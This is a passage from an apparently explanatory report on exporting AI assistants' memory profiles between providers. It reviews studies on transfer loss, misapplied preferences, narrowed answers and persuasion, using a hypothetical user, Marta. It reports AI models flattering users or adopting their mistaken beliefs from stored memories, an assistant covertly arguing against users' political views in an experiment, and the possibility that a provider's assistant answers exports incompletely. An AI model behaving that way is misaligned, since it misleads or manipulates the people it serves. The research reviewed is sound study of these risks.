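DeepakNess (2026), a blogger, ran Anthropic's prompt in Gemini and got dated entries about his Mac, his Raspberry Pi (a small hobby computer) and his automation software. He had not realised that Gemini saved such facts, so the prompt helped him inspect his profile. But he could not tell from the reply alone whether Gemini had stored those sentences or had written them after searching his chats, since the neat format would look the same in both cases. The dates might be when Gemini saved the facts or when he mentioned them.

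The old provider can also influence the result, because it writes the instructions its assistant follows. It could tell the assistant to answer briefly, leave out inferences or refuse. None of the companies is known to do this, but a user's right to transfer her profile is not secure if it depends on a competitor's assistant answering in full. A file export is harder to weaken unnoticed, since the user can compare it with the chats on her screen.

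The new assistant then rewrites the exported text. Claude picks out what it considers key information and stores that. As a hypothetical example, if the export and the import each preserved nine entries out of ten, about eight out of ten would arrive. Neither Anthropic nor Google gives real figures in its instructions. A user can check the import by comparing what she pasted with Claude's new entries. The export is harder to check in ChatGPT, because the memory summary she would compare the reply with is itself incomplete. Someone who still has the older list of saved memories can avoid this problem for those entries by copying the list instead.

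### Marta's eight entries on the way to Claude

Based on the companies' instructions, the table shows what would probably happen to each entry if Marta moved from ChatGPT to Claude using Anthropic's current prompt.

| Entry | In ChatGPT's reply? | In Claude afterwards? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Use bullet points, at most 150 words" | Very likely, since the prompt asks for it first | Very likely |
| Her CV | A few facts from it, such as her job | The facts, but not the file |
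| Log of late-night use | No | No |
| "Vegetarian" | Likely | Doubtful, because it has nothing to do with work |
| "Afraid of failing at a career change" | Uncertain; ChatGPT may leave it out or soften it | Possible, because it concerns her career |
| "Prefers financial caution" | Likely | Possible |
| "Sister has diabetes" | Possible, since the prompt asks about family | Doubtful, because it is about health and not work |
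| Vector trained on her ratings | No | No |

The instruction about bullet points should transfer, but Claude's focus on work makes the tool more likely to drop "vegetarian", which is true, harmless and useful, than Marta's fear of failing, which she might prefer to leave behind. She can tell Claude directly that she is vegetarian, but only if she notices that the entry is missing.

"Prefers financial caution" is the entry most likely to cause trouble without anyone noticing. The prompt includes an instruction to preserve the user's own words where possible, but none to mark which entries are inferences. ChatGPT's guess about Marta's attitude to money therefore appears in the same format as facts she stated herself. A date would help a little, since "last April" might remind her of the course fees. Once she pasted the entry into Claude, Claude would store it as something she had provided,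 with no way to tell that ChatGPT had inferred it.

Marta can prevent this by changing the prompt to exclude sensitive information, as Anthropic notes, or by editing the reply before she pastes it. The manual tool allows, almost by accident, the review that the ethical arguments support. But the procedure doesn't require this review, and someone who has been promised an import in under a minute may well paste the text unread.

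If Marta lived outside Europe, she could send her whole ChatGPT archive to Gemini instead. Gemini would then receive her own words and the context that the description leaves out, including the chats that show why she asked about savings accounts. It would also receive everything she wrote about her sister and her bad weeks in spring. She could delete those chats from ChatGPT before exporting, but she would have to find them among two years of conversations.

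A new assistant could also find more in the archive than the old one had saved. Dash and colleagues trained and prompted three freely available models to imitate ChatGPT's memory. Two of the researchers rated about four fifths of the entries from the best-performing setups as very similar to the originals. The team then had the models write an entry for every message in their test data, whereas ChatGPT had saved one for only a small share of those messages. This produced far more entries, and the share containing personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. Google does not say that Gemini does this with imported chats, but an assistant that did could build a fuller profile of Marta in a day than ChatGPT had built in two years.

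## Transfer experiments: does a profile work in a different model?

Marta's profile may improve Claude's answers less than it improved ChatGPT's, even if every entry reaches Claude. Researchers have begun to measure this loss by having one model write a record and another answer questions from it. Most of this work dates from 2026.

### Where the benefit can get lost

Two models can interpret the same sentence differently. Given "Prefers financial caution", one assistant might mention risk in its answer about pensions, while another might leave out shares. A stronger model does not always make better use of a record. Wang and colleagues found that, with adjusted prompts, GPT-5-mini scored 2.6% higher than the larger GPT-5 when both answered from MemMachine's stored conversations.

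The new assistant may also search differently. If it doesn't find the entry about course fees when Marta asks about savings, the entry won't affect its answer, even though it was transferred.

The vector trained on her ratings works only with its original model, even if the new model uses vectors of the same length. Models also split words into different fragments, so *MIGRO* (2026), a memory system built to keep working after its original model is replaced, has to recombine the old fragments before the new model can use them.

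Adjusted weights depend on their original model too, since a model with different layers may have nothing for them to correct.

### Measuring how much survives

A simple measure compares the imported profile with a *native* one, which the new assistant built itself from the same history:

share of the benefit that survives = (imported − none) / (native − none)

Suppose an assistant's answers suit the user 60% of the time with no profile, 72% with a native profile and 69% with an imported one. The native profile adds 12 points and the imported one adds 9, so the imported profile provides three quarters of the native one's benefit. In the earlier example of Marta's switching costs, any share above 20% was enough to change her six-month decision.

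The share can exceed 100% if the old assistant built the better profile, and it can be negative if imported entries mislead the new assistant. The share is unreliable when even a native profile barely helps, because it is then one tiny difference divided by another.

### One history, two models

*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) used 48 artificial histories with 160 questions about each. The questions included ones about plain facts, changes over time and contradictions. The answers were random codes that no model could know from its training, so models scored effectively zero without memory.

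Two small models whose weights anyone can download, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each turned the histories into free-form notes of limited length. Each also filled in a fixed form that specified the kinds of facts to record, such as a project's deadline, and left only the values open. Each model then answered the questions from its own records and from the other's.

| Record | Correct answers by Llama | Correct answers by Qwen |
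| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes written by Llama | 38% | 34% |
| Notes written by Qwen | 48% | 47% |
| Form filled in by Llama | 85% | 99% |
| Form filled in by Qwen | 84% | 99% |
| Original history, read whole | 71% | 91% |
| Original history, searched for passages | 53% | 56% |

Qwen got about 72% as much benefit from Llama's notes as from its own, while Llama got about 126% as much from Qwen's notes as from its own. These effects cancel out on average, so Goyal and Ray did not find the average loss of more than five points that they had planned to test for, even though someone moving from Llama to Qwen would still lose some of the benefit.

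The score depended much more on which model wrote the notes than on which model read them. Qwen's notes were almost equally useful to both models, and Llama's were poor for both. In a preliminary trial, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the evidence needed to answer the questions and Llama's kept 65%. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80% of the errors with notes to the writing stage. Having Qwen rewrite Llama's notes in Qwen's style did not help. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) trains two additional models to rewrite a memory for whichever model will use it, but rewriting cannot restore facts missing from the notes.

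If this holds for commercial assistants, whether Marta's import succeeds depends mainly on how completely ChatGPT answers the export prompt, and less on whether Claude reads the reply correctly.

The fixed form survived the switch almost perfectly, but Goyal and Ray had designed it around the same kinds of facts that the questions asked about. "Vegetarian" would fit such a form easily, while "Afraid of failing at a career change" would not. The big assistants also have no common form to fill in: *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) points out that the memories of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude share no schema. (Proposed formats come up in a later section.)

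Models did much better with the original history than with the notes when they could read all of it. This favours sending the whole archive, as Gemini's chat import does. But two years of chats may be too long to read at once, and most of the advantage disappeared when the models had to rely on search. Goyal and Ray deliberately used a basic search, which missed the necessary passages about 40% of the time.

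Search can also get worse without anyone noticing when a provider changes the model that computes its embeddings. Goyal and Ray upgraded to a newer version of an embedding model. Accuracy was 43% with the old embeddings, 48% after they had recomputed half of them, and 54% after they had recomputed all of them. The half-finished upgrade caused no error message because both versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers. Recomputing everything cost about one cent per history. Marta's switch to Claude avoids this problem because Claude receives text, but the operator of a shared context store would face it at every upgrade of the embedding model.

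### Noticing a change and working out the new value

A profile also has to stay correct after it arrives. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated people with twelve months of email, chats, calendar entries, contacts, tasks and notes. A memory system derived 48 items from each person's records. Forty-two were facts, such as an employer or a diet, and the other six depended on the person's own definitions. For example, one person's "important contacts" might be everyone she had met at least a certain number of times in recent weeks.

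When a different model took over maintaining the memory, at least 97% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct. Of the 41 items that failed, 32 were based on definitions.

Exporting the memory to a second program lost nothing at first either. But the second program could detect later changes only if the export included a record of what each item depended on. The two programs shared a data model, so exporting between competitors' programs would probably be harder.

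This is experimental support for including provenance in a transfer. The text Marta pastes into Claude doesn't record where her preferences came from, so once she has paid her course fees, Claude won't be able to tell from it that "Prefers financial caution" should be reconsidered.

A memory that detects a change must also produce the right new value. Xu and colleagues changed some of the definitions and compared two memories that both used Qwen3.5-9B. One detected none of the changes, and 7.5% of its values for the affected items were right. The other detected nearly all of them and had the model work out new values, of which 6.7% were right. Scoring only the final answers would not have distinguished these two failures.

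None of the four open-weight models in the study got more than 25% of such values correct after any kind of change. They did better when they wrote a short program to calculate the value from the records. After changes to the records, writing a program closed 57 points of the 83-point gap between Qwen and exact calculation.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, got 92% right when it had every relevant record, but 50% when it had only a selection of them. Reading every record took up to 44,000 tokens (word fragments) for a single item. Qwen3.5-9B got 7% right even with every record, so its low score reflects limited ability rather than missing evidence.

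Goyal and Ray also found that rewriting notes to repair them never reached 90% of native performance without the original history. With the history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of 76 cents. Llama never did, because it hit its output limit before finishing. Marta therefore has a reason to keep her exported chats even if she gives Claude only a summary, though keeping them increases her privacy risk.

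### Summaries of taste

Goyal and Ray tested facts with one right answer, but other researchers have tried to move preferences. In *POPI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to turn a few examples of answers a user had preferred into a short text summary. For explanations of scientific topics, the summaries averaged 53 tokens, compared with more than 3,000 for the raw examples.

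They then gave the summaries to eight other models, including two commercial ones. GPT-4o compared the answers each model gave with and without the summary, and chose the one that better suited a description of the user that the models had not seen. If a summary had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the answer written with it 50% of the time.

| Task | Average of eight models | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
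| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations for different levels of knowledge | 71% | 70% | 77% |
| Reviews in the user's preferred style | 80% | 74% | 81% |
| Role-play with complex personas | 53% | 38% | 59% |

A summary written by a small model can evidently help much larger models that weren't used to train the small one. Such summaries helped with simple preferences about level and style. In the role-play task, the examples contained little information about the user, and Claude did better without a summary.

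A readable profile isn't always portable, though. In a side experiment, Chen, Liu and colleagues trained the summarising model and the answering model in alternation, so that each adapted to the other. The summaries grew to about 2,000 tokens. When the original answering model used them, its answers won only 17% of comparisons, against 53% with summaries from the normal procedure. A company that tunes its memory feature closely to its own model could therefore lock Marta in without intending to, because she could read her profile but a competitor's model couldn't use it well.

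Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, trained a model to write summaries of a user's preferences that other models can use. On the kind of data that model was trained on, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, correctly picked the user's preferred response 70% of the time with these summaries and 47% with its own. On unfamiliar data, the figures were 75.7% and 74.9%. The transferred summaries worked at least as well as the model's own, but the results include no score without a profile, so we can't calculate what share of a profile's benefit survives the transfer.

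The same study tested whether summaries from one activity worked for another. Summaries of people's preferences in conversation helped a model predict their choice of news articles with 75% accuracy. Summaries of news clicks predicted preferences in conversation with 51% accuracy, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Chat histories may therefore be better material for a general profile than the clicks and likes some companies rely on.

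*Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) found a much larger loss between commercial models. Claude corrected transcripts of spoken air-travel queries using written rules that a model from MiniMax had worked out. These rules reduced the word error rate from 6.68% to 6.08%, while rules Claude had worked out itself reduced it to 3.94%. The MiniMax model's rules therefore gave about 22% of the improvement that Claude's own rules did (0.60 of 2.74 percentage points). The rules concern a task and not a person, so this result is weak evidence about Marta's import, but it is a reason not to treat 72% as typical.

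### Moving adjusted weights

Some researchers personalise a model with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained on one user's data. An adapter depends on the original model, which matters even to people who never change provider, because their provider will eventually replace the model.

In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied profile transfer using film-tagging data from 19 users. Each model had to predict which of 15 tags a user would give a film. The researchers compared an adapter trained on film tagging in general to one retrained on the user's own tags. Here, the first adapter's score serves as the score without a profile, and the second adapter serves as the native profile.

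| Change of model | No profile | Native | Imported | Share that survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor update of Qwen3-4B, old weights copied | 44.5% | 58.3% | 51.6% | 51% |
| Same update, Heirloom's method | 44.5% | 58.3% | 58.1% | 99% |
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, Heirloom's method | 38.9% | 56.7% | 56.2% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, Heirloom's method | 46.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% | 88% |
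| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, Heirloom's method | 43.3% | 57.2% | 56.7% | 96% |

Copying the weights lost half the benefit even though the updated model had the same structure. A published method for converting weights did far worse. In the researchers' implementation for the two Phi models, it produced 8.9% accuracy, compared with 26.3% for the new model with no adapter.

In Heirloom's method, the old personalised model tags the films again, and the new model trains on those tags. This works because it doesn't move any weights. It requires the film descriptions but not the user's original tags. The phone runs only one model at a time. A typical transfer took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery.

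The method suits a phone maker that controls both models. If Marta's old assistant had personal weights, OpenAI would have to keep running it while Anthropic trained a new assistant on its replies. No provider has an obvious reason to help a competitor this way.

Some researchers have tried to transfer a model's internals more directly. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) reports converting adapters between the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma model families without training data, using a different method from the one that failed in the Heirloom tests. *LatentPort* (2026) translated the working state of a 4-billion-parameter model into a form that a 9-billion-parameter model could use to continue without rereading the text. The paper presents this as evidence only that such a transfer is possible under favourable conditions, and warns that it could fail with a different internal layout. Adjusted weights and internal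 states can therefore sometimes move between models, but text remains the only practical way to carry a profile between rival companies' assistants.

### When old entries override new ones

A transfer copies the profile as it was on one day, so its entries can become outdated. The harm from outdated entries can exceed the benefit from correct ones. *TEPA* (2026) tested this by reversing users' preferences so that new feedback contradicted the old profile. After a full reversal, the success rate was 14% with a memory that only added entries and 84% with no memory, which makes the ratio negative for such a profile.

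This happens because the software's search matches an entry about spicy food to a question about dinner just as well after the user has stopped eating spicy food. TEPA's own method withdraws old entries when new evidence contradicts them, but even this did only about as well as having no memory.

Complete reversals are probably uncommon. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed how real users' interest in 1,554 categories of content changed over time, counting each user's interest in a category separately. In 77% of cases the user kept returning to the category, and in 13% the interest was fading. If Marta's preferences followed this pattern, most of her profile would still be useful after a year, but she would have to find the entries for fading interests.

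How a memory system stores a change in preference also matters. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) followed one simulated user's food preferences through 20 tasks. One system kept a running summary and crossed out spicy food and pork when she stopped eating them. Another searched her past records, and its average reward was 0.18 lower, mainly because it failed to retrieve entries it had stored. *TransMem* (2026) stores the change itself, so the model can distinguish current preferences from abandoned ones. It had the best overall scores in two tests of personal memory.

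An export could do the same for Marta with an entry such as "Saved cautiously for course fees until 2027, then stopped." This would be harder to misuse than the old entry or a blank, but it would also give the new assistant a record of her former preferences, which someone hoping for a fresh start may not want.

The experiments above mostly test whether an assistant can find and apply the right preference. An assistant may also apply a correct preference where it doesn't belong, and the next section covers behavioural experiments on that problem.

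### Simulated people and small models

Most of the people in these experiments are invented. Goyal and Ray used scripted histories, and Xu and colleagues generated theirs from templates with definitions that a program could evaluate exactly. Liu and colleagues used some real users' choices, but acknowledge that they could only simulate the transfer by recombining existing datasets. The film tags in Heirloom also came from existing user histories, but predicting a tag is far simpler than advising someone on a career.

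These designs let researchers locate an error, but they are better suited to entries with a right answer. A researcher can check whether a model retrieved the code for a deadline, but can't check in the same way whether Claude gives "Prefers financial caution" the right weight when Marta asks about becoming a teacher. The experiments are therefore least informative about the entries that raised the most serious ethical objections.

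Most of the histories were also short. All of Goyal and Ray's histories fit into the models' input at once. Chen, Liu and colleagues inferred preferences from four or eight examples per user in the three tasks above, and the film users had between 92 and 251 films each. MemShift is an exception, with about 2.2 million tokens per simulated person. *HorizonBench* (2026) spreads conversations over six months and includes the user's original preference among the wrong answers, which shows whether a model never found the preference or failed to update it. That design would suit a test of imported profiles, where an outdated preference may look new.

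The small models probably make some losses look larger than they would be today. Llama-3.1-8B left out a third of the evidence when it wrote notes, and current commercial models should do better. Sonnet 5.5's results in MemShift also suggest this. But losses could be larger in practice because real profiles contain vaguer entries and companies don't give a competitor's assistant the original records.

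The tests with Claude and GPT-4o-mini put text directly into the models' input instead of using the consumer products' memory features, which select and rewrite what a user imports. None of these experiments moved a ChatGPT profile into Claude or Gemini. Donated chats like those Dash and colleagues collected would make such a test possible, if the donors agreed. Researchers could give the same conversations to one account on the new assistant so that it builds its own profile, import the old assistant's profile into a second account, and leave a third empty. The donors would then say which answers suit them.

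## Behavioural experiments: how a profile changes answers and persuasion

An entry can transfer intact to a new assistant and still do harm if the assistant applies it to the wrong question. "Use bullet points, at most 150 words" suits Marta's recipes but not a report she has to write for the bank. A profile may also help an assistant change her mind or a company sell her something. Researchers have measured the effects on answers fairly well, on persuasion less well, and on selling hardly at all.

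### Preferences applied where they don't belong

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) paired everyday requests with stored preferences. For each pair, the correct choice is to ignore the preference, include some suggestions that fit it alongside general ones (support), or make every suggestion fit it (dominate). In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help her sleep. GPT-4.1 generated the test items, and 953 remained after people checked them. The table gives the share of correct choices when there was one preference to judge.

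| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

The models were this bad at ignoring irrelevant preferences even though their instructions told them to judge whether each one applied. The task was harder with several preferences. When the input contained three to eight preferences, all irrelevant, people rejected the whole set 75% of the time, while GPT-5's score rounded to zero. A real profile creates this situation constantly, since most of what an assistant has stored about Marta is irrelevant to her next question.

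Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their figures fit this only if Qwen2.5-7B is left out, since it was the smallest of the four models and the worst at ignoring such preferences. None of the four is current, so the exact scores are weak evidence about today's assistants.

The problem seems at least partly fixable. The researchers had models consider how the user would have worded her request if she had wanted the stored preference to apply. For example, someone who wanted a strong rhythm would be unlikely to ask for help falling asleep. This improved the models' judgements by about 35% and resolved nearly 80% of the bad cases collected from a large commercial assistant. The new assistant can use this method without changing the profile it receives.

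### A narrower range of answers

If Marta asks for ideas for a free weekend, the profile entry "Prefers financial caution" may lead the assistant to suggest mostly cheap ones. She might never notice, because each idea is reasonable. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*MemBubble*, 2026) measured this narrowing with 1,000 preferences taken from real conversations. They hid each conversation among unrelated ones, then asked a question in the same category but about a different situation. For example, if a user had preferred Python for one kind of program, the question would be about choosing a programming language for something else.

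Each model answered each question ten times. Another model then grouped answers that would be equally useful to the user, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of the ten answers that fall into group j. The entropy H is 0 if all ten are equivalent and 1 if they split evenly between two groups. GPT-6 Sol averaged 1.46 without memory and 0.67 with Mem0, a widely used memory system. Across six models and five memory systems, entropy was 34% lower on average with memory than without. With memory, all ten answers were equivalent in about a third of cases, compared with 6% without it.

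Giving the models the whole conversation history had almost no effect on average. The narrowing appeared when a memory system selected what the model received, and it tended to shrink as the researchers added more unrelated conversations to the history. This could be a problem for Marta's import, because the text she pastes into Claude is a short selection with nearly all the unrelated material removed.

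Users can't easily undo this loss of variety. An instruction to give diverse answers did little by itself. Rewording the question ten ways or raising the temperature (a setting for how random a model's word choices are) produced more variety, but answers with memory were still less varied than answers without it.

Marta wants her profile to narrow some answers. When she asks for dinner ideas, "vegetarian" should rule out most possible answers. Tan and colleagues chose questions that didn't call for the stored preference, but they accept that people could disagree about individual cases.

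### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether information about the user makes it worse. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

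Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chats, and with a memory profile extracted from those chats. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with memory profile | Change with full chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 |
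| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The models received the profile together with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction increased sycophancy more than the facts in the profile did. Even artificial chats containing nothing about the user raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini. The result for GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, suggests that a model can use a profile without flattering its user more.

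The researchers also asked two of the models to explain political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Access to the students' chats made no significant difference by itself. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to that student's views, on a four-point scale, than when it had inferred nothing.

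A profile can also contain a user's mistakes. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) preceded factual questions with a plausible but wrong memory, such as a user's recollection from school that the Great Wall is visible from space. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 24% to 52%, and accuracy fell from 56% to 40%. The questions were neutral, so a user who had forgotten the old conversation would have no reason to suspect it had affected the answer.

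*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful experiment for someone considering a profile transfer. The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a wrong belief about science, medicine or morals. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the answer the user's belief suggested. These are the results for GPT-5.2.

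| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories extracted by Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories extracted by MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories extracted by Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Memory extraction seems to cause most of the sycophancy, because it can keep the user's claim and lose the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the simulated assistant had supported the user's view (44%) or criticised it (42%). The rate fell to 7% if the user then admitted the mistake. Summarising the whole conversation, or including the assistant's side when extracting memories, also reduced sycophancy.

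Suppose Marta once wrote that people who change careers after 40 always regret it, and ChatGPT gave her good reasons to doubt this. If she never replied, a profile might contain only her sentence. Anthropic's import prompt includes an instruction to preserve the user's own words, which could make this more likely. An archive of whole chats would include the correction, but the new assistant might leave it out when it extracts its own memories from the archive.

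The conversations in this experiment were short and artificial, and the moral cases, unlike Marta's decision about teaching, had answers on which most people agree. Still, the gap between the two columns supports the earlier concern that errors in entries about values do more harm than errors in plain facts.

### What personal details add to persuasion

An assistant that agrees with Marta leaves her opinions unchanged. A company might instead want to change them, and a profile could help it choose the argument most likely to persuade her.

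The best-known evidence on how a profile changes persuasion comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated a social or political question with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these facts did better 64% of the time.

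That figure combines the effect of facing GPT-4 with the effect of the facts. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates their effect. The original article reported this difference as significant, with a P value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error, which changed the value to 0.07. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 49%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The experiment was too small to show whether personal details help. Even so, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published a month after the correction, cites the experiment as confirming that personalisation is decisive.

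Personalisation had a small effect in a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. It moved opinions by an additional 0.43 percentage points on average, and by less than 1 point with every method tested. Telling models to provide plenty of facts and evidence had a much larger effect, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 when models were simply told to be persuasive. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

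After the correction, the two studies conflict less than they first appeared to, because the smaller study's wide interval includes very small effects. The studies' designs may explain any remaining difference. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it couldn't overwhelm anyone with facts, and choosing the right argument may have mattered more. It was also instructed to use the personal details to persuade.

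Neither study used anything like a two-year profile. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models each participant's initial opinion and explanation of it, and in some versions nine facts such as age and political party. These details help a model guess which arguments appeal to people like Marta, but they don't show that she is saving for course fees or afraid of failing.

More personal tailoring can also make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks, and an assistant then argued against this advice. In some versions, it explained its arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The neutral version persuaded people most. However, the tailored version said that its explanation was based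 on the participant's background, which may have made people wary. An assistant that used Marta's profile without mentioning it might have a different effect.

### Weeks of use

A single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor model of using the same assistant for two years. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own assistant, which 3,160 registered voters used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against the user's position on universal basic income whenever the topic was relevant. Another group used an ordinary assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

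Eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the quiet persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point, an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by about 21 points.

The main obstacle was that the topic rarely came up. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but basic income still never came up with 40% of them. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to praise it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained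 three weeks later.

This is more reassuring about politics than about purchases. Few people ask an assistant about basic income, but Marta asks about savings accounts and teaching courses unprompted, so a company that wants to influence those decisions already has the opportunity.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied personal advice by having 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot used summaries of earlier sessions for one group, a description based on a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but personalisation made no measurable difference to this. It also did not make them accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions in a separate task.

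The questionnaire group resembles people who import a profile, because the chatbot had a detailed description of them before the first message. After the first session, these participants were about 0.4 standard deviations less inclined to follow its advice than those whose chatbot had no personal information, but they caught up over the week. Their initial reluctance may have come from the chatbot's instructions to personalise rather than from how much it knew about them. The chatbot for the group with session summaries also had instructions to personalise, and that group showed nearly the same reluctance on the first day, when there were no earlier sessions to summarise.

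The number of personal details in participants' messages grew faster when the chatbot used earlier sessions, so memory may encourage people to reveal more. Using a profile could therefore lead people to reveal more information to add to it. However, the effect was small, and participants' own ratings of how much they had disclosed did not differ between groups.

### Memory and advertising

Advertising gives a company a direct reason to use what its assistant has learned about users. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its apps. It said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics to select ads. OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It said it would match ads to the current conversation and past chats, that the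 ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers would not see users' conversations. Google said in December 2025 that there were no ads in the Gemini app and no plans to add them.

These policies separate the ad from the answer. If OpenAI keeps its promise, a college can't pay to have its expensive teaching course recommended in an answer, but an ad for that course could still appear below a sympathetic answer about Marta's fear of failing.

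The evidence on whether such matching works is indirect. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports four 2024 studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which messages ChatGPT tailored to people influenced them more than untailored ones. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the tailoring used psychological traits such as personality, and the effects extended to how much people were willing to pay or donate. But the participants read prepared messages, and none of these studies measured whether ads chosen from an assistant's memory lead people to buy more.

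The political experiments may also underestimate a profile's commercial value, because they fixed the topic and measured how much personal details improved the argument. An advertiser benefits from a profile earlier, when deciding who sees an ad and when. "Saving for course fees until 2027" identifies Marta as a likely customer for a student loan, even if the ad uses the same words for everyone.

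### Has anyone tested an imported profile?

None of these studies compares an imported profile with one the new assistant built itself, and none randomly assigns people to import their profile or start afresh. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to provide a handoff document from their old assistant, so some of them probably had an imported profile. The researchers didn't randomize this request, so the results can't show what effect the documents had. Repeating the study and withholding a random half of the documents would make it possible to measure their effect.

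*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. Its 87 participants generated profiles by running a prompt, similar to Anthropic's and Google's import prompts, in their own ChatGPT accounts. They could edit the profiles, and they added recent events from their lives. A model then answered each of their real past questions twice, once with the nine most relevant entries and once with none. Participants chose the answer they preferred.

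| Model answering | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 60% | 10% |

So the same kind of profile seemed to help with two models and hurt with the third. People's preferences also depended on how strongly the instructions pushed the models to personalise. People preferred the answer without memory by 49% to 35% when the instructions were to use personal details whenever possible, but slightly preferred the answer with memory when the instructions were to use those details only where they would clearly improve the answer.

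The researchers selected pairs of answers that differed a lot because of the profile, so these figures don't apply to everyday questions, where a profile may change very little. People's choices were also unstable. Ten participants who judged the same pairs again three days later favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

The study also casts some doubt on experiments in which a model stands in for the user. Among pairs where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, whereas GPT-5.2 as judge chose it 67% of the time. Chen, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge when they tested whether short summaries of a user's taste work in other models. Their judge had a different task, but the summaries might have impressed real users less.

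### What portability changes

If Marta imports her profile, a company that wants to exploit her worries can learn them on the first day instead of waiting for her to reveal them. The risk comes from entries such as "Afraid of failing at a career change", which took months of conversation to produce and which she would never type into a registration form. Her age and occupation add little risk, since any company can ask for them when she signs up.

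Marta's opt-out from personalised ads, like her choice about training, does not transfer to the new provider. If that provider funds its free plan with advertising, she should check its ad settings before importing anything, and leave information about her fears and finances out of the import.

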